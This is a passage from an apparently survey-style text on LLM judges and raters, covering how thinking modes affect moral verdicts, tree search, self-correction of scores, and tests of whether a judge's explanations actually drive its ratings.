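The paper also tested three popular multi-step methods, and all three did consistently worse than simpler ones. They were G-Eval, which uses general evaluation steps; Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own draft; and debate, in which copies of a model argue with each other. RAND, an American research institute, similarly found that an automatic grader with a single rubric had lower errors than more complex pipelines, and that splitting the rubric into separate criteria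 consistently did worse than simpler approaches.

A follow-up, *Mixture of Graders*, compared 13 methods on 1,000 solutions to 500 problems and on one of the earlier test sets. Comparison with a reference answer was again the best method on average, but in hindsight some other method was best on 76% of problems. This figure overstates how much choosing a method for each problem would help, because with 13 methods, one will often beat the usual choice by luck.

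### Moral verdicts with and without thinking

Moral judgments have no reference answer, so Madur measured how often thinking changed them. The five models judged 100 scenarios three times each in each mode, and Madur used each model's majority verdict. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and dilemmas about autonomous weapons.

The verdict was a choice between two options, such as permissible or not. The reply also had to pick the ethical framework behind the verdict from a list of six, and end with two or three sentences of reasoning and a statement of the principle. Both modes therefore included a short rationale, but it came after the verdict and couldn't affect it.

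| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed few verdicts. The two models that thought longest changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed more than Gemini while using a sixth as many tokens. Claude changed only 1% of its verdicts, but it thought so little that this is weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

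Some of these changes would have occurred anyway. When a model judged each of the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its verdicts disagreed on up to 7 scenarios and its framework labels disagreed on 4 to 22. Taking the majority removes part of this noise, and a second set of replies in the same mode would show how much is left.

Madur concludes that thinking changes the label a model gives its reasons more often than it changes the verdict. The figures fit that conclusion, but a choice among six labels also offers more ways to change than a choice between two. Many acts are defensible under several frameworks, so a model can switch labels without changing what it would permit.

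Across all 100 scenarios, the five models agreed with one another about equally well without thinking (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78) and with it (0.79). On the 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented without thinking, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 out of ten without thinking to 6.7 with it.

That rise may be partly due to how Madur chose the 21 scenarios. They were the ones the models had disagreed on in the first mode, and items chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, regardless of what else has changed. The same effect should reduce agreement on the other 79, which began as unanimous, and one model did disagree with the rest on four of them when thinking was on. Madur also notes that the rise would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

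Thinking may have made some models more even-handed. Ten of the base scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a cue such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking. The number fell from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Each of these drops is a difference of only one or two scenarios.

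The wording of the question can produce larger effects than these. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, more often accepting harm to one person to save several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with newer reasoning models. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" to turn a runaway trolley from five people toward one, and mostly declined to give a clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time, about as often as the reasoning models. The apparent difference in moral outlook was mainly due to GPT-4o's reluctance to give advice.

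The results were less consistent in the footbridge version, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. When the prompt described the scene in full, the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini accepted the push 43% and 71% of the time, and the two ordinary models never did. When the prompt asked about permissibility instead, the ordinary GPT-4o-mini accepted the push 92% of the time and o3 only 9%. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but wording matters just as much when testing the thinking setting.

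Himmelreich also ran the same trolley prompt twice on the same version of GPT-4o, nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. Anyone who tests the two modes a week apart could mistake such a change for an effect of thinking.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral decisions in health care, collects ratings on graded scales, so it can detect shifts that would leave Madur's two-option verdicts unchanged. It tests 12 models and runs seven of them both with and without thinking, with ten separate sessions for each condition. Within a session, the model's context includes the whole conversation, just as a human participant would remember earlier answers. An early rating can influence later ones, so a small effect of thinking on the first answer could grow over the session.

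### Training raters on inferred human reasoning

In all these studies, the models reasoned in their own way. Another approach is to teach them how people reason about a rating, but most collections of human ratings contain only the numbers, because writing down reasons takes much longer than choosing a score.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used reasoning models to generate the reasons missing from human ratings. For each item, DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss-120b read the rating instructions and produced 16 chains of thought, each ending in a score. The researchers kept only the first one whose score matched the human rating. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write these chains of thought followed by the score.

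Training a model on ratings together with DeepSeek R1's chains of thought raised its average Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.197 to 0.281 across eight kinds of rating, covering stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191, slightly worse than no training. This comparison may overstate the benefit of including the reasons, because the starting model was itself a reasoning model and training on bare ratings taught it to answer without its usual reasoning. In TRACT, where the training took account of how far off a score was, a judge with no explanations did nearly as well as the full method.

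The matching step is also a weak test of whether the reasons resemble human ones. On a five-point scale, a model that picked scores at random would have about a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.8¹⁶). DeepSeek R1 doesn't guess at random, and a match on the first try is more informative than one on the fifteenth. But for the items where it matches human ratings least often, the chain of thought that is kept may be an unusual argument that happened to end on the same number.

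The researchers also used the inferred reasons in a way that needs no training. They had a language model summarize the reasons into a new rating guide, with a step-by-step procedure and a fuller description of each score. Four large models from different companies then rated the same items with the old and new guides. With the new guide, the models' average tau with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and they agreed more with one another.

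For example, people gave one story a 2 for complexity. With the original guide, which described a 2 only as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements", Claude gave it a 1 because the plot was incoherent, and DeepSeek gave it a 3 because its surreal details seemed complex. With the new guide, the models had to identify the story's elements first and then judge how well they were developed, and both gave it a 2.

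The gains varied between kinds of rating. Training raised tau from 0.177 to 0.463 for a story's complexity but lowered it from 0.275 to 0.048 for how engaging the story was. The average squared error for engagement also fell, from 1.94 to 1.36, so the trained model's scores were closer to the human ones even though the two rankings had become almost unrelated. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect a lack of good examples. It is also possible that readers find stories engaging for reasons that the chains of thought didn't capture.

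### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Before thinking settings were common, Sprague and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. The studies of thinking suggest why a similar division should appear in ratings. When a judge counts the factors of 7, it works out a fact that the prompt doesn't state and that determines the right answer. In Dana's case, the prompt already contains all the relevant facts. People who rate her act 4 disagree with people who rate it 6 about how much the returned wallet should count, and a judge that reasons for longer still has nothing to check its view of that against.

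Thinking can still change a moral or aesthetic rating by giving more attention to one consideration than another, as happened with the predictions about shoppers. The new score may be no closer to what people would say, so a large change is not evidence of an improvement.

Many ratings combine the two kinds of question. A judge can check whether a summary contradicts its article, but how well the summary reads is largely a matter of taste. Even when a rubric clearly describes each score, the raters may share conventions that the judge doesn't know.

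In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found signs of this in seven sets of graded human ratings, mostly of dialogues, essays and chatbot replies. Three recent LLM judges rated the same items at their default reasoning effort and again at high effort. On six of the seven sets, all three scored lower on average than people did, and high effort did not change this. It raised the cost by between a quarter and a little over double. On essays by learners of English, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the LLM judges put more than 4.2% there. Some of that gap arises because the researchers rounded up human averages that fell halfway between two levels.

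They suggest, but have not tested, that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If so, a judge could not learn how generous the raters usually were, however long it reasoned about an essay. Every judge in the study ran with reasoning on, so the results only compare more reasoning with less.

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the three LLM judges with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed answer and never writes any text. On the graded items where Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. At high effort the figure was 97%. On the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed.

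## Searching over reasoning and revising a score

A model writes its chain of thought in one direction. It can write that an early step was wrong, but it can't delete that step, and everything it writes afterwards depends on it. Search methods deal with this by having the model write several possible next steps and continue only from the best. In self-correction, the model finishes its answer, then criticizes it and tries again.

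Researchers developed search and revision methods mainly for problems with checkable answers. Both methods also require the model to judge its own work, so they have the same weaknesses as LLM judges.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, treat a problem as a branching tree. The root is the problem itself, and each branch adds one step of reasoning, or "thought". A state is the problem plus the steps taken so far. An ordinary program runs the search and calls the model when it needs to:

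1. The model proposes several possible next steps from each current state.
2. The model evaluates how promising each resulting state is.
3. The program keeps the best few states and drops the others.
4. The program repeats the cycle until the steps add up to a full solution.

This is breadth-first search. Yao and colleagues also used depth-first search, which follows the most promising state as far as it will go. If the evaluation falls too low, the program backtracks to the previous state and tries another branch.

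A step has to be small enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, but large enough to evaluate. A whole book, for example, is too long to write coherently in one step, and a single token is usually too small to judge.

### One round of the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player uses each of four numbers once, adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts complete a game.

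After each proposed equation, the model rates whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Yao and colleagues sampled this rating three times per step. The ratings in the table are invented, and "sure" scores 2 points, "maybe" 1 and "impossible" 0.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Verdicts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
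| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 |

If the program keeps two states, it drops the third, which cannot reach 24. In the next round, the model might extend the first state with 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. The last step is 4 × 6 = 24.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023. It solved 74% with a search that kept five states, and 4% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. About 60% of the chains of thought had failed by the end of the first equation. Taking the most common answer from 100 chains, as in self-consistency, solved 9%.

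The search used much more computation than a single chain. A fairer comparison gave chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts at each game and counted the game as solved if any attempt was right. This raised its success rate to 49%. These results are now of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

### When the model misjudges a step

"Sure", "maybe" and "impossible" form an ordered scale, so each evaluation is a graded judgement. If the model had called 4, 4, 10 "impossible" and 10, 13, 13 "sure", the program would have dropped a good start and explored a dead end. Keeping more states gives some protection against such errors. GPT-4 solved 45% of the games when the search kept one state and 74% when it kept five.

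The crossword experiment shows this kind of error more directly. GPT-4 filled in five-by-five crosswords, and the program abandoned a partly filled grid whenever the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible to answer. The search solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because it didn't recognize them. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

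When the researchers stopped the program from abandoning states, it found the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which the original search had failed to solve. However, it submitted only one of the four as its final answer. The share of correct words also fell from 60% to 41.5%, so the search did better with a flawed evaluator than with none.

A larger model may not be better at judging reasoning steps. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) attributes the advantage of larger models to generating better steps, not to telling good steps from bad ones.

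Yao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write a coherent four-paragraph passage in which each paragraph ended with a given sentence, a task with no correct answer. GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted five times for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 then rated the resulting passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence on average, compared with 6.93 for passages written from a single plan. Because GPT-4 had also chosen the passages, the higher rating may only reflect its own preferences. But some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred the passage produced by search in 41 cases and the one written from a single plan in 21.

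### Tree search for ratings

Later search systems use different kinds of evaluators. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists some systems that use the same model for reasoning and evaluation and others that train a separate evaluator. RethinkMCTS, a system for writing code, combines the model's evaluation with test results. Without such tests, the search depends entirely on ratings. *VIDEE* (2025), a system for planning text analysis, has several LLM judges score each step for complexity, coherence and importance, then combines their scores to guide the search. It also lets a person pause the search and intervene.

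Researchers have also used tree search to improve language models that act as judges. *MCTS-Judge* (2025) breaks the question of whether a program is correct into simpler checks and searches over them. This doubled one 16-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of programming problems, and deeper searches improved it further. Unlike a moral rating, however, the question of whether code works has a definite answer.

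*Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (Meng and Mao, 2025) comes closer to graded judgements, but it searches over scoring rules instead of reasons about a particular item. Each state in the search is a set of criteria, each with a guide to what earns which score. Each step adds a criterion or makes an existing guide stricter or more lenient. The program evaluates a set by having a model score examples with it and comparing the results with known ratings, so the search gets outside feedback. The prompt for new items then includes one of the best sets.

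For Qwen2.5-32B, the Spearman correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.546 with direct scoring, 0.569 when the model first wrote its own criteria, and 0.600 with the learned rules. On student essays, agreement was low with all three methods. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.131, 0.071 and 0.163, in the same order. On product reviews, the learned rules did no better than the model's own criteria. The comparison favors the learned rules because only they were learned from rated examples. Comparing them with rules written from the same examples without a tree search would show how much the search contributed.

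None of these systems searches over possible explanations of a single act and then returns a rating. Doing so would raise a problem that the Game of 24 doesn't have. Nothing plays the part of 24, so the evaluator would have to decide which explanations are good, and its preferences would change the score. If the search keeps an explanation e with probability w(e), the score distribution becomes

P(s | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) × w(e) × P(s | x, e) / Σₑ P(e | x) × w(e)

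In Dana's case, the mean score over all explanations was 4.69. Suppose the search always keeps explanations about the theft but drops half of those about the returned wallet. The mean rises to 4.90, although no new information about the act has been added. The change is an improvement if there is good reason to prefer the theft explanations, but a bias if the evaluator favors them only for their fluency.

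### Criticizing an answer and trying again

Revision also improved the four-paragraph passages. When GPT-4 wrote one passage and revised it up to five times instead of searching, the coherence score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the 7.56 from search.

For a rating, self-correction adds a third step after the explanation and the score. Having written explanation e and score s₀, the model writes a critique c and then gives a revised score drawn from

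P(s | x, e, s₀, c)

In Dana's case, the model might first give a 5, then write that it had left the returned wallet out of its explanation, and change the score to 4. The first score remains in the context, so it can influence the revised score even when the model finds fault with the first one.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this loop. A single model writes a draft, then gives feedback on it and rewrites it for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback. The prompts include examples of feedback that identifies a specific problem and suggests a fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, useful feedback would be that this is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be faster.

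They tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks, including improving code, replying in conversations and inventing acronyms, and reported an average gain of about 20 points. That average mixes different kinds of measurement. In the conversation task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4% of the time. The 49.2-point gap is the difference between two preference rates, so it can't be compared directly with an increase in the share of problems solved.

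On mathematics problems, the gains were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points. The models could evidently fix some of their mistakes but rarely found them.

### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that earlier studies overstated the benefits of self-correction. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so only wrong answers got another try. Accuracy can't fall under this rule, and on multiple-choice questions even random guessing would raise it.

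Revision with the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, one round of revision cut accuracy to 38.1%. The table shows results without the key, in percent.

| Model | Math, first answer | After one revision | After two | Commonsense, first answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
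| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Except for GPT-3.5, each model answered only 200 questions of each type, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. But no revised result in the table is better than the first answer.

The wording of the review prompt may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5's prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 had a more neutral prompt, which stated that the answer could be correct or incorrect, but they still did worse after revising. Wording did make a large difference for Llama 2, whose accuracy in mathematics after one revision was 43.5% with that prompt and 58.0% with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct.

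Huang and colleagues conclude that the basic problem is that models can't reliably tell whether their reasoning is right. They also suggest that the first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, so a further prompt may only pull the model away from it.

Both studies found almost no benefit from self-correction in mathematics, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction might work for style or safety, where models are better at judging what they have written. Ratings fall somewhere between mathematics and these areas because they often mix checkable facts with matters of taste.

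Later work is divided on how well models can correct themselves. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that they have this ability, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot" in language models and looks for ways to reduce it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2024 method by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves. A model trained this way might review its answers better than the models Huang and colleagues tested, which lacked this training, but an improvement on mathematics or code wouldn't show that its revised ratings were any closer to people's.

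### EQ-Bench and the revision of emotion ratings

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) applied self-correction directly to numbers. It tests how well language models understand emotions. In its original form, a model read a short, tense dialogue and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. In one example, Cecilia accuses Brandon, an art critic, of dissecting art like a dead body, and the model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive he feels at the end.

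In a single reply, the model had to give its first scores, critique them step by step and revise them. Paech wrote the reference answers, so the test measures agreement with one person's reading of the dialogues. A program rescales the model's four ratings to add up to 10, adds up their differences from the reference and subtracts that total from 10. For example, ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. If the reference is 1, 0, 4 and 5, the differences add up to 4, and the answer gets 6 points.

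Revised ratings scored 9.3% higher on the test than first ratings, on average. Weaker models gained the most, and some models did worse after revising. Repeated runs of the whole test typically varied by 2.93%, so chance is unlikely to explain the average gain. It could explain a small change in any one model.

However, the revised scores may have improved because the model reasoned step by step before giving them, not because the critique corrected anything. The model had given its first scores without any reasoning. Explain-then-score also puts the reasoning before the scores, so it might have produced the same gain without any first scores to criticize. A prompt that asked for the analysis and then a single set of ratings would test this.

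The rescaling also hides changes in the overall level of the ratings. If a model halved all four ratings after its critique, its score would not change. The 9.3% gain therefore reflects better relative ratings of the emotions, and doesn't show whether revision made the ratings higher or lower.

A model's published EQ-Bench result was the higher of two totals, one from its first ratings and one from its revised ratings. If the two totals varied independently by 2.93%, taking the higher would add about 1.7% on average by chance, even if revision had no effect. The comparison behind the 9.3% figure doesn't have this bias.

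EQ-Bench has since changed. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes version 3 as a set of role-played conversations about situations such as relationship conflicts, so the original revision step no longer indicates how current models score on the test.

### A judge that reviews its own verdict

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested having a model revise a verdict in a separate call. An LLM judge first wrote a short explanation and then gave its verdict, for example on whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. The same model, acting as a "second-level judge", then received the original task and the judge's full output, and could either approve the verdict or replace it with a new explanation and verdict.

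The researchers tried this with six models and three versions of the first prompt, on 534 items covering eight tasks. Nearly every combination did worse with the review. The largest drops were in two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The average F1 scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each fell by 0.01.

A drop of 0.01 is too small to show that the review did harm, though it does show that the second call brought no benefit. GPT-4o also had little room to improve, since its best F1 score without a review was 0.96. These are older models, and the verdicts were binary. On a seven-point scale, a reviewer could move a score by one point instead of reversing a verdict, which might make both small corrections and small unjustified changes easier.

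### Reviewer scores that fell in the third round

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with graded scores. In the third round of a dialogue about a research paper it was reviewing, a Claude model lowered its scores for soundness and contribution from 3.5 to 3 and for overall quality from 7 to 6, and left presentation at 3. It explained that the conference accepted only 30% of papers, so it had to be stringent, and that this paper didn't seem to be a breakthrough.

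Lu and colleagues present the new scores as the model correcting itself. But the quoted explanation doesn't identify an error in the first review, so the model could instead have applied a stricter standard.

The model's ratings also showed little sign of tracking quality. Across all the papers, its scores for contribution had a correlation of only 0.159 with those of human reviewers. It gave accepted and rejected papers almost identical average scores, 2.84 and 2.85.

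### Why a score changes, and how to find out

A revised score can differ from the first because the model has new information, because being asked again implies that the first answer was wrong, or because scores vary by chance. Each possible cause requires a separate control.

A feedback prompt can give the model information that the first prompt lacked, without the researcher noticing. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, GPT-3.5 had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly require all the concepts, while the feedback prompt had the model identify missing ones. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts without revision, compared with 67.0% after revision in the original study. Revising these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

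The same control would help with the research paper. If the 30% acceptance rate came in a later prompt, including it in the first would show whether Claude starts with the lower scores. If Claude brought up the rate itself, the researcher would need to find out why its scoring became stricter only after further dialogue. A researcher can also add information between ratings, such as the name of a text's author, to test whether the model reports that it affected the score.

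The researcher can measure the effect of being asked again by repeating the request without a critique. Self-Refine includes a version of this test, in which ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on its first attempt, 24.8% when it revised without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. About a quarter of the gain therefore came without any feedback. For ratings, the second request should state that keeping the score is acceptable, because the model may otherwise treat the question itself as evidence that the score was wrong. The researcher can also ask whether the score is too high in some requests and whether it is too low in others, to check whether the wording pushes the revised scores up or down.

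Chance is the easiest cause to underestimate. In the example of Dana's act, two independent ratings by the same model would differ 62% of the time, even without a critique or new facts. If the first score were a 6, the highest the model gives her, a new rating would be lower 86% of the time. A researcher who asked for a review only of unusually harsh ratings would therefore see most of them fall and might attribute the drop to the critique.

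The control is to run the original procedure again in a new conversation and count how often the score changes. When Lu and colleagues did this for a different task, judging solutions to practical problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 8 of 20 cases. Biskupski and Kleber's judges were much more consistent, with at least 95.5% agreement over five runs, but they ran at a temperature of zero and chose between only two verdicts.

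Suppose a researcher has a model rate 100 moral cases under all of these conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Average score | Cases where the score differs from the first |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 4.7 | |
| New rating in a separate conversation | 4.7 | 35% |
| Asked again, no critique | 4.5 | 30% |
| Critique, then asked again | 4.2 | 45% |

The average score falls by 0.5 points after the critique. Being asked again accounts for 0.2 of that, and adding the critique, which includes both the instruction to write one and what the model wrote, accounts for the other 0.3. Many individual scores would also have changed without any review.

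Testing whether the revision helped still requires human ratings, and the methods compared should use the same number of model calls. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, they got 83.0% accuracy using nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. For ratings, the equivalent test would compare the revised score with the average of as many independent explain-then-score runs as the revision procedure has calls.

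## Testing whether changing the explanation changes the score

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the score. One part of faithfulness is causal dependence, meaning the score changes when someone changes only the explanation. The other part is disclosure, meaning the explanation mentions the factors that moved the score.

A difference between scores given with and without an explanation doesn't establish that the scores depend on what the explanation says. Some of the difference may come from the instruction to explain. Comparing average scores can also miss real dependence. If explanations raise half of a judge's scores by a point and lower the other half by a point, the average stays the same even though every score depended on its explanation.

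Scores that match their explanations don't show that the explanations affect the scores. A weak essay will tend to receive both a critical explanation and a low score, and it might do so even if the explanation had no effect on the score.

### Four ways to tamper with a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning to test whether its answers depended on it. The model, a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets. It reasoned first, usually for three to six sentences, and a second prompt then asked for the single most likely answer.

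Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the later sentences matter. The researchers kept none of the sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all four, the other three didn't determine it.

Inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning tests whether its answer depends on the content of that reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four TVs, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. A second model changed the 24% in the first model's reasoning to 20%. The first model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't an option, so it chose 4.67%. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning itself and may have corrected the mistake.

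Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots tests whether reasoning helps only because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the test sets. Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. When a model that couldn't see the question reworded the reasoning, accuracy barely changed.

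The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns show roughly the average share of edits that changed the answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Test set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
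| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning can be a misleading way to judge how much a model's answers depend on that reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other dataset except AQuA.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning first. In general, when an answer stays the same after every edit to the reasoning, the model may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have been able to reach the same answer from the question alone. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its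 answers, so they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. The models are long out of date, but the tests work on any model whose reasoning a researcher can edit.

### Swapping the explanation under a rating

All four edits can also be used to test ratings. A researcher could cut off the explanation of Dana's act before the part about the returned wallet, change the $200 to $2, reword the explanation, or replace it with dots. A more direct test is to keep the item the same and replace the explanation with one that supports the opposite judgment.

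Let S(x, e) be the score for item x after explanation e, and let e′ be the other explanation. The average size of the change is

E|S(x, e) − S(x, e′)|

The average difference between two scores given after different explanations is above zero even if the explanation has no effect on the score, because scores vary from run to run. The researcher therefore needs a baseline, which is the average difference between two scores given after the same explanation.

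In Dana's case, the judge gives a 5 or a 6 after the theft explanation and a 3 or a 4 after the wallet explanation. Two scores given after different explanations differ by 1.7 points on average. Two scores given after the same explanation differ only by chance, by an average of 0.41 points (0.32 for theft and 0.5 for the wallet). If the judge ignored the explanations, the two averages would be equal, but the first is about four times the second.

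Neither explanation should state a verdict, or the test will mostly measure whether the judge copies it. Both should also be true of the item, because a judge that gives little weight to a false explanation is working correctly.

Using two items as well as two explanations separates the weight a judge puts on the item from the weight it puts on the text. Suppose a judge rates a strong and a weak essay from 1 to 7, each with a favorable and an unfavorable explanation, and gives these invented average scores:

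| | Favorable explanation | Unfavorable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Weak essay | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Changing the explanation moves the strong essay's score by 1.4 points and the weak essay's by 2.0, an average of 1.7. Changing the essay moves the score by 1.8 points with a favorable explanation and 2.4 with an unfavorable one, an average of 2.1. Scores would be the same across each row if the judge ignored the explanations, and the same down each column if it relied only on them. These averages aren't fixed properties of the judge, since a wider gap in quality between the essays or more forceful explanations would change them.

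### Arguments for and against an answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. For 100 commonsense questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against the plausibility of each answer. People and 17 language models then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

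One question is about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against it is that people in many households share one. Neither argument adds any evidence about the person in the question.

The table shows average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations. The last two columns show the weights, calculated the same way as for the essays.

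| Raters | Correct answer, argument for | Correct answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument against | Weight on answer | Weight on argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.84 | 2.72 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| OpenAI models | 4.25 | 2.28 | 3.14 | 1.52 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Other models | 3.94 | 2.42 | 3.26 | 1.99 | 0.56 | 1.40 |

People gave about equal weight to the answer and the argument, while the models gave the argument about twice as much weight as the answer, or more. The models rated the correct answer with an argument against it lower than the wrong answer with an argument for it. On the other 50 questions, which tested general knowledge, people gave more weight to the answer (1.19) than to the argument (0.77), but OpenAI's models still gave more weight to the argument (1.89) than to the answer (1.18).

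This is good evidence that ratings depend on the text the model is given. Each model rated each combination only once, so the study doesn't measure how much repeated ratings vary. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain shifts this large in averages over so many questions and models. The models are also fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini.

Favorable arguments lowered people's ratings of correct answers by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others, but raised the models' ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers take it to be only plausible. A researcher who writes explanations for a swap should therefore check whether they raise or lower ratings, and shouldn't assume that people and models will react alike.

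### Planting reasons in a model's own thinking

Nearly all the models read arguments that GPT-4o had written, and a model may treat another model's text differently from its own. The argument may be presented as the user's words, which a chat model has learned to take seriously. It may also contain points that the model would almost never make, or contradict what the model would have written.

Arguments against an answer affected OpenAI's models more than the others. Palta and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's models favor text from GPT-4o, which wrote the arguments. But GPT-4o also wrote the arguments for an answer, and those affected both groups about equally, so a general preference for its writing doesn't explain the pattern well.

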